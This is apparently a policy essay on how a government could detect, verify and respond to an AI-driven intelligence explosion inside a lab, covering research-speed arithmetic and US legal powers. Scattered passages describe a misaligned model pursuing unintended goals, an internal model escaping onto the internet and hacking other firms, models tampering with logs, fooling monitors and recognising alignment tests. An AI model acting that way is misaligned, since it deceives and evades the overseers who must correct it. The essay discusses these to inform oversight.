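# What a government can do on discovering an intelligence explosion already underway inside an AI lab

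## What a government would be facing

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which speed up the research further. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, are openly trying to automate their research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in an August 2026 report that leaders of two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, expect full automation by 2028. A month earlier, more than 1,300 lab employees had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to control its pace. Full automation might not set off an explosion. IFP says it could only keep progress on its present trend, since labs may run short of data, and gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. If the loop did take hold, a government could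 have days or weeks to decide what to do about models that nobody outside one company had used.

The loop would begin with internal use, in which a lab runs a model for its own work, including research, without releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, assumes that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them. These internal models often have more freedom than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes versions that comply with any request, and research systems that, unlike a customer's chatbot, can read a company's code, change its experimental code and launch training runs.

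### How fast the clock runs

The AI research multiplier is how many times faster a lab's algorithmic research goes with its AI systems than without them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes algorithmic progress as reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier by comparing a lab that uses AI in its research with the same lab without it, when neither gets a large increase in computing power. If the lab without AI needs ten weeks to match one week of progress at the lab with AI, the multiplier is 10.

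Because the measure covers the whole research process, it comes out far lower than the speed-up on any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if AI made coding about 100 times faster, research as a whole would go only about five times faster, since researchers must still choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If coding took up four-fifths of each research cycle, for example, the remaining fifth would limit the speed-up to five times even if coding took no time at all. A lab can therefore truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code while its multiplier is still small. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote a large majority of the company's production code but had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

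AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to quantify an intelligence explosion. It follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain month by month as its models take over its research. In one ending the lab races on, and in the other it slows down. The five authors offer the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in a hypothetical crisis. Their later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had, but the arithmetic of the explosion does not depend on the dates.

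In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, so a year of algorithmic progress takes about five weeks. Governments rarely finish anything important in that time, but they sometimes move quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models and lifted the restriction 18 days later, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. At a multiplier of 10, those 18 days would cover 180 days of algorithmic progress, so a briefing that was accurate at the start would be about six months out of date by the end.

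"Six months" here means what human researchers would have achieved in their next six months, including any diminishing returns they would have met. A lab with a high multiplier reaches the hard limits sooner. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that had been halving every year. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times, so it would level off after 18 to 37 days.

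Total progress speeds up by less than the multiplier, because labs also improve their models by using more chips, and AI researchers cannot get chip factories and power plants built ten times faster. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms and added computing power each supply about half of normal progress. If algorithms improve at ten times their usual speed and computing power grows at its usual speed, total progress runs at (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5 times its normal speed, which the scenario gives as about 5. The even split is a rough assumption, and a lab that got more of its progress from algorithms would speed up by more.

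Chips also limit the multiplier, since researchers need them for experiments. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Even so, the lab's algorithmic research goes only about 50 times faster than it would without AI.

The table applies the same arithmetic to four multipliers that OpenBrain passes through in 2027.

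| AI research multiplier | Time for a year of algorithmic progress | Algorithmic progress in 18 days | Total progress in 18 days, with chip supply growing as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 6 months | 3 months |
| 25 | 2 weeks | 15 months | 8 months |
| 50 | 1 week | 2.5 years | 15 months |

Each row uses a fixed multiplier, but in an intelligence explosion the multiplier would rise. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 25 for an AI system that matches the best human researcher but works faster and in many copies, and at 250 for one that is vastly better than any human researcher. By their median estimate, human researchers alone would need 19 years to get from the first system to the second. With the AI systems doing the work, the median dates are four months apart. Their 80 percent interval for the 19-year figure runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and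 they acknowledge relying heavily on intuition, so four months is only one scenario to plan for.

### Why officials may hear late

When a lab releases a model, users report what it does, researchers test it and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, and regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

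A government that tests every model before release can still be behind what the labs have internally. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, criticizes safety policies centered on pre-release testing. By the time a model is released, it may have been in use inside the lab for some time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and within a week revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

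Some reporting rules cover internal use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper find that the summaries need not include the underlying test results, and that the state cannot independently verify them. The quarterly interval is also a problem, because at a multiplier of 10, one quarter contains two and a half years of algorithmic progress. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, but very fast research would not obviously count as an incident. IFP notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an episode in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

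Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts by conceding that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company has begun to publish its own figures, including an estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, as reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures are useful, but the company chooses what to measure and when to publish.

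The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes a case for more optimism about governments. It argues that evidence will pile up well before the decisive moment, that national security officials will notice it before politicians do, and that a few of them could turn up at each lab and ask to follow its progress. This seems right about the general trend, which anyone can follow in the press, but officials could know the trend without knowing one lab's multiplier this week. In AI 2027, a few dozen US officials know what OpenBrain's January model can do, and the president hears about its successor by May. The White House grasps what is happening only in August, when the multiplier is 25, because a speed-up of two or three times had been easy to dismiss. The scenario is fictional, though its authors had watched many people play through similar crises.

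### The moment of discovery

The lab itself may tell the government. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the lab OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Defense Department because only the executive branch can stop it, and the executive branch might find out anyway. A lab can give a fuller account than anyone else, but it chooses what to include and may be wrong about its own models. OpenBrain later assures the president that its systems are fully obedient. Soon afterward, its newest system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the lab's own safety researchers can find only circumstantial evidence of this.

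A whistleblower would more likely bring a narrow set of documents and a strong view of them. In the scenario, someone leaks an internal memo on the signs of misalignment to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House has to work out its response in public. Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 covers some employees, Kwon and Casper find no equivalent in the RAISE Act, and IFP lists a federal whistleblower bill from May 2025 among those still before Congress. Tighter security can also reduce the number of whistleblowers. When OpenBrain's staff need clearances, those sympathetic to AI safety lose their posts or their access, for fear that they will talk.

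A government with no lab of its own to question would most likely learn of an intelligence explosion from an intelligence agency. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* notes that American agencies face strong historical objections to operating at home, but those objections don't restrain foreign agencies. In AI 2027, Chinese spies know the full abilities of OpenBrain's January model. Britain, a close ally, does not, because OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment but had defined deployment as public release. Intelligence of this kind tends to be incomplete, and officials may be unable to check it with the lab without revealing their source.

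Whoever brings the news, officials will probably start with a claim about speed and little else. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues want from labs give a fair idea of what would be missing:

- how far the internal model's abilities exceed those of the public one
- what share of the lab's computing power for running models goes to internal ones
- whether the model works unsteered for minutes, hours or days at a time
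- how many of the changes to the lab's training process a human expert reviews
- whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it

Officials would also want to know whether anyone had already copied the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. In the AI 2027 scenario, stealing the weights takes less than two hours.

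### Five responses and three constraints

A government has five broad options. It could issue a pause order, a binding instruction to stop specified training, AI-run research or internal use. It could set up a joint oversight committee, in which officials and lab executives share authority over the lab's most important decisions. It could carry out a security takeover, controlling the lab's physical, computer and personnel security while ownership stays private. It could nationalize the lab, taking ownership or full operating control. A government can also build up control through contracts, rules and appointments without acquiring ownership, which is often called soft nationalization. Finally, it could choose acceleration and help the lab go faster, for example by directing more chips to it.

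These can be combined, and the government in AI 2027 considers all five. After the theft, it adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. It puts off nationalization when technology industry advisers warn that this would destroy what makes the company valuable. It draws up a plan to seize other companies' data centers for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Finally, it creates an oversight committee, whose first major decision is whether to stop all internal use of the newest model.

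Whichever response a government prefers, it faces three constraints, one of which is legal authority. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* holds that existing US law is adequate for taking control of such a technology, but its author claims no legal expertise and took the list of relevant statutes from a chatbot. In practice, the law has been less settled. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic relied on a use of export control law that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented, and it did not settle whether the US government can dictate who uses an AI system.

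A government may also lack technical expertise. IFP judges that the US government doesn't have the institutions to keep up with the signs of full automation or to advise political leaders on a response. It calls for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Without their own experts, officials would have to rely on the lab to tell them whether an order was workable and whether the lab had obeyed it.

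The third is fear of a rival. The lead matters here, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the lab's current capability, and officials may know it even less well than they know the multiplier. In September 2026, Axios reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." In the scenario, OpenBrain's oversight committee hears much the same argument. The Chinese lab is two months behind, the evidence of misalignment is inconclusive, and the chief executive proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The scenario's two endings branch from that meeting.

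## Checking within days whether the claim is true

All five responses depend on a claim that officials would first have to check. It has three parts: the lab's research has sped up, AI is the cause, and each new model speeds the research up further. A lab whose research doubled in speed once and then held steady would not be in an intelligence explosion.

The closest precedent for such a check came when Anthropic let METR's evaluators examine how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between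 March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 28 person-weeks. To finish in one week, a government would need 28 equally skilled people who could divide the work perfectly, and a lab at least as cooperative as Anthropic was.

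### The first week

Officials should secure the records first. Companies routinely delete old logs, and a misaligned model that can change the lab's code might be able to alter the evidence. The lab would need to keep its training logs, chip schedules, records of what its AI agents did and saved versions of recent models, and copy them to machines that its models cannot reach. A cooperative lab could start within hours. If the lab refused, officials would need legal power to demand the records. Either way, the records may have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents.

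The next step is to get experts into the lab. They need security clearances, which usually take months, and experience training large models, which few people outside the labs have. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The team could begin with dated test scores for every recent model, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and no lasting change of pace at Anthropic, but that adding the internal models rules this out. Scores are quick to collect, but strong models now score near the maximum on many tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving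 rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

By the end of the week, the team should give a probability for each part of the claim, state what evidence would change it, and record any dissent. It would then have to keep updating these estimates as the research progressed.

### Chips and the share of work led by AI

Chip records show how a lab divides its computing power between customers, training, experiments and its own AI researchers. They are hard to fake and quick to copy. In an intelligence explosion, a large and growing share would probably go to AI systems doing research, but the size of that share doesn't indicate whether the research is any good. The records are more useful for testing whether the lab is progressing faster simply because it bought more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused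 Anthropic's acceleration. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, so a government would have to insist on it.

Anthropic says Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. One would expect a rise like this early in an intelligence explosion, but the percentage doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the AI-led 26 percent took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times faster. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if some of what Claude leads is work that nobody would have done before. The 26 percent estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

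Counts of code and experiments have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind those figures. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are getting more than twice as much done, but far less than eight times.

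### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is measured after the first stage of training, before the model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant through reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

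Something clearly changed at OpenAI, but the cause may not have been AI doing the research. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and caught up on unused computing power. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026, close to the bend in the line, as two years of research coming to fruition. This explanation is unproven, but an assessment team would have to rule it out.

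Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a test of raw prediction would miss.

Loss can also stay flat while a model improves a great deal. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure its effects. A sudden fall in loss is therefore a good reason to start an investigation, but a steady trend is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

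### Controlled comparisons and the AIR-10 test

The most direct way to measure a multiplier is to compare teams that have the AI with similar teams that don't. AI that gives a lab a multiplier of 10 is called AIR-10. To pass the AIR-10 test, teams with the AI must achieve as much in one week as similar teams achieve in ten weeks without it.

The drawback is that the test takes ten weeks. If the answer is yes, the lab would have made nearly two years of algorithmic progress by then, and the result would describe a model it had long since replaced. The lab would also have to spare enough good researchers for differences between teams to average out.

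Those researchers might refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) began a new experiment on software developers in August 2025 and judged the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. The problem would be worse inside a lab where people have built their working day around AI agents.

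A quicker substitute is to give the model the question behind an unpublished research paper, let it work for six days with a budget for experiments, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The model can't look up the answer, and the authors know the problem well. This tests whether the model can do open-ended research, but doesn't measure how much the whole lab has sped up. Teams could start such tests on the first day and have some results before political leaders had to decide.

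### Interviews

Interviews take a day or two and can uncover what logs don't, such as who first had an idea and what is delaying the work. The most useful questions would be about particular events. For example, a team could ask several people separately what the AI contributed to each of the lab's last few algorithmic advances.

General impressions of speed are much weaker evidence. In METR's early-2025 experiment, 16 experienced developers expected AI to save them time, but their tasks took 20 percent longer (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In a survey on AI use published in May 2026, METR (2026) warned that there was little way to test whether respondents' perceptions were accurate. The same month, METR (2026) found that a staff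 survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends having a third party do the interviews and defining the speed-up precisely.

Definitions matter because the same lab can truthfully give very different numbers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, while METR found overall progress only about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the two can fit together:

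- If algorithms speed up but the growth of training compute does not, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
- If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and computing power stays fixed, research output rises with the square root of labor, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labor.
- Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so labor must keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's rough estimate for today to about 10 times.

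By this estimate, Anthropic's AI research multiplier is 2 or 3, well short of AIR-10, even though its researchers may feel ten times faster. An official who heard "ten times" in an interview and mistook it for the multiplier would badly overestimate how fast the lab's research was progressing.

### Telling a jump from an explosion

Even good evidence that AI has sped up research does not settle the third part of the claim. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's comment thread that is still running, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, so it may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around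 the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

METR thought that factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributed most of the current pace to AI. Cotra's last step also counts against a one-time gain, because if discoveries keep getting harder, sustaining the faster pace requires more and more labor. On a chart of internal test scores, I would expect a one-time gain to appear as a steeper straight line and an explosion as a line that keeps bending upward. A few weeks of scores may not be enough to tell them apart unless the multiplier is already high.

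### Depending on the lab and its AI

Most of this evidence comes from the lab, and the lab's summary may differ from what its staff believe. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government that had read only the public version could have missed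 that possibility.

Outside experts can't fully solve the problem if the lab controls what they see or publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A government team would need that access and the right to show its political leaders everything it found.

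The team will also be tempted to use the lab's AI, because no group of people can read millions of lines of logs in a week. METR used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. That was reasonable in an ordinary assessment, but in a crisis the model itself might be under suspicion, and a misaligned model might make the evidence look harmless. Testing its honesty first may not help much, because the model may recognize the test. Another of METR's *Notes* describes an examination of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

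It would be safer to have another company's model review copies of the logs, have people check a random sample of its conclusions, and plant a few known problems to see whether it reports them. The other model may be less capable and miss things, but it is less likely to share the first model's goals.

### What a positive finding would justify

Suppose officials initially think the claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and the team would confirm a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true, and the team would confirm 80 of them. It would also confirm 90 of the 900 false ones. Only 80 of its 170 positive findings would be correct, so a claim the team confirms has about a 47 percent chance of being true.

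These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 30 percent, the same finding would leave a probability of only 23 percent. A second positive finding, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the original 47 percent to 88 percent. Two teams working from the same lab-supplied figures would not be independent, so their agreement would add much less.

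If the probability that the claim is true is 47 percent, a measure is worth taking when its benefit if the claim is true is more than about 1.1 times its harm if the claim is false. Preserving records, enlarging the team, guarding the model weights, briefing leaders and drafting orders all easily meet this test. Halting internal use of the newest model for a few days probably does too, since it would give a second team time to work while the research is paused. Nationalizing the lab or seizing other companies' data centers would be very hard to reverse, and a finding that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right is not enough to justify either. A negative finding would lower the probability to about 2 percent, which would justify ending most of the response but not deleting the records.

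### Who in government could do the work

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the natural agency to lead the check in the United States, because testing advanced models is already its job. But it is small for the task. The 2024 appropriations act set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, while IFP now recommends $84 million a year for CAISI. Its leadership has also been changing. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become its director.

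The National Security Agency (NSA) has staff with security clearances and deep experience of computer intrusions, so it could check whether someone had stolen the weights or tampered with the logs. The Energy Department's national laboratories have scientists with clearances and some of the world's largest supercomputers, so they could help analyze chip records and rerun experiments away from the AI lab. Neither was set up to judge whether a new training method is a breakthrough, and most of the people best able to do that work for the AI lab or its competitors.

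The best plan would therefore be to assemble a joint team before a crisis. CAISI could lead it, with staff from the NSA and national laboratories and a reserve of outside researchers who already hold clearances. The team could agree terms of access with each lab, record normal chip use and research speed, and rehearse the first week of a crisis. It could also run the AIR-10 test continuously before any crisis, so that officials would have a recent measurement when one began.

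Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would already know the lab's systems when someone raised an alarm, which would give a government part of what it needs to check the claim within days. But the plan is voluntary and covers only one company, and a government would still need some experts who answer to it alone.

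## Legal powers that can be used without a new law

Officials may need legal power even to check whether an intelligence explosion is underway, and they would need more to impose any response the lab opposed. Congress could pass a new law, but probably not within days. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) reviews the US statutes that might let the government track and license the most advanced models, and concludes that a full system for doing so would almost certainly need new legislation. Existing law offers more help with controlling one company for a few weeks, which is what a government needs in a crisis.

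### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is probably the most powerful statute available. Congress passed it during the Korean War, and three of its seven original parts, called titles, remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes all three. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them first. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Title VII contains various other powers, including the power to collect information.

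To issue an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president need only judge it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and doesn't have to declare an emergency. Congress has widened the definition of national defense several times, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. An intelligence explosion would probably fit that definition.

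Most of these powers are temporary and will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them. They were due to expire on September 30, but a stopgap spending law postponed the date (Congressional Record, 2026). As of December 3, Congress was still negotiating the package to follow that law, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Without an extension, a president who discovers an intelligence explosion after December 11 will not have the main statute for dealing with it.

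*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides Title I of the Act into two powers. One is the priority contract, which requires a company to fill the government's order for something it already sells before other customers' orders. Agencies use these contracts regularly, including for software, and nobody seriously disputes that they are legal. In an intelligence explosion, a priority contract could put government testers first in line for a lab's AI, or a lab first in line for new chips.

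Under the other power, which goes much further, the president can compel a capable company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has otherwise rarely used allocation, so courts have hardly tested its limits. The plan in AI 2027 to seize other companies' data centers would have to rely on the allocation power.

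Such a plan might also have to pass a stricter test, which requires the president to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this test as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute's wording applies it to control over a material's general distribution in the marketplace. The test would therefore probably apply to an order diverting most of the country's AI chips, but not to an order to one lab.

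Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the most useful provision for checking whether an intelligence explosion is underway. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, apparently relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Officials could use the same power to demand training logs and chip schedules.

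The Commerce Department could send such a demand within a day. But it has mostly used section 705 to survey whole industries, and a lab might argue that continuous access to its internal systems goes beyond an inspection. If the lab refused, the government would have to ask a court to enforce the demand, which could take up much of the week officials had set aside for checking the claim.

A company that received a Title I order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Rozenshtein expects this because willful refusal is a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 would be trivial for a large lab, but its executives could face a year in prison. The act also protects a company from customers' lawsuits when complying with an order forces it to break commitments to them.

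Title VII could also help several labs pause together. Competitors that agree to limit production can violate antitrust law, but the DPA lets the government approve voluntary agreements that protect them from antitrust liability. This provision would remain in force even if the rest of the DPA expired. Title VII also sets up a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service, which might ease the shortage of experts.

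### Ordering a product the lab does not make

A government might demand more than a lab's ordinary service, such as the newest internal model for government testers, or a version retrained to remove a goal that worried them. Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act can compel a company to supply something it doesn't already make.

Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, read the Defense Production Act broadly and think it lets the government order a company to provide something it does not already supply. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and didn't. The Commerce Department's own regulation gives Baker some support, because it lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply unless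 the department directs otherwise.

The major questions doctrine also supports the narrow view. Under it, courts doubt that Congress meant to grant a power of great economic or political importance through vague wording. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so its use to compel companies is to be expected. That answer is strong for a priority contract but weakens as an order moves further from the company's existing business.

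The outcome would then depend largely on how a judge described the order. If the government demanded an existing model without the contract terms that limit its use, officials could argue that they were ordering the same product on different terms, while the lab could argue that its restrictions are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad language on allocation slightly favors the government.

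Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government could still point to the DPA's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. The nearest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a much weaker basis than the DPA, but a judge in a DPA case might be just as reluctant to make a company build something it objects to.

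A lab could also claim that training a model involves editorial choices and that forced retraining would violate its right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that the First Amendment protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The claim would be strongest against an order to change a model's values and weaker against an order to fix a security flaw.

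An unreleased model is a harder case than either of these. The lab has already built it but doesn't supply it to customers, so the regulation would let the lab refuse the order unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise. Officials who wanted the internal model should therefore get that direction at the same time as the order.

Even if a judge upheld an order to remove a misaligned model's goals, the lab might not know how to do it.

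### Using a production law to stop production

The DPA exists mostly to make companies do more, while a pause order would require a company to do less. Critics of President Biden's AI order objected that the act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues considered this argument legally dubious. The argument is weak against a reporting rule, since a company can file reports and keep producing, but it is much stronger against an order to stop training.

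The best reply relies on the power of allocation. Giving a scarce material to one user means denying it to another, and during the Korean War the government limited how much metal civilian manufacturers could use. By the same logic, the president could allocate a lab's chips to national defense for 30 days and spend that time testing the newest model for misalignment and security flaws, which would leave few chips for AI-run research. A priority contract large enough to fill the lab's data centers would have a similar effect and draw on a better-established power.

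A judge might see this approach as a pretext. If the government claimed all of a lab's chips but used only a tenth of them, the lab could argue that the order was really a ban. Officials would have a stronger case if they had enough useful testing to use all the chips, which would take preparation and more experts than the government now has. They could also claim only the chips that the lab used for research and leave it the ones that serve customers.

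Another part of the DPA can be used to argue both for and against reading the act as a power to halt research. It lets the president block foreign purchases of American companies, and presidents have used it to stop Chinese buyers from acquiring chipmakers, so the act does contain restrictions. But Congress spelled out that restriction, which suggests that it would have done the same for a power to halt research.

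A president could reasonably argue that the Defense Production Act allows a short pause, because the order would resemble a temporary claim on the lab's capacity. The argument would weaken the longer the order lasted, and would be poor for a pause with no end date.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement through a public rule, which usually takes months. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a license. The letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it.

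Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can send such a letter about any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might meet this condition, but evidence that a model was speeding up research would not be enough unless officials could connect the research to such weapons.

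Export controls can apply inside the United States, because the rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national anywhere as an export. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic, which Just Security infers was issued under the 2018 act, applied to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models. Labs employ many researchers from abroad, so a similar letter about an internal model could considerably disrupt a lab's work.

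The letter would still be a poor way to stop an intelligence explosion. American citizens could keep using the model, and so could permanent residents under the usual rules. More importantly, the letter would not restrict an AI system running on chips in Texas, because the system is not a foreign national. If AI systems were doing most of the research, the letter could remove some of the people supervising them while the research continued.

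A lab would have limited grounds to sue, since Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing federal agencies. It could argue that the department had exceeded its powers, because research by Americans in the United States is not an export. It could also make a First Amendment claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute over export rules for encryption, that the amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which humans do not write or read.

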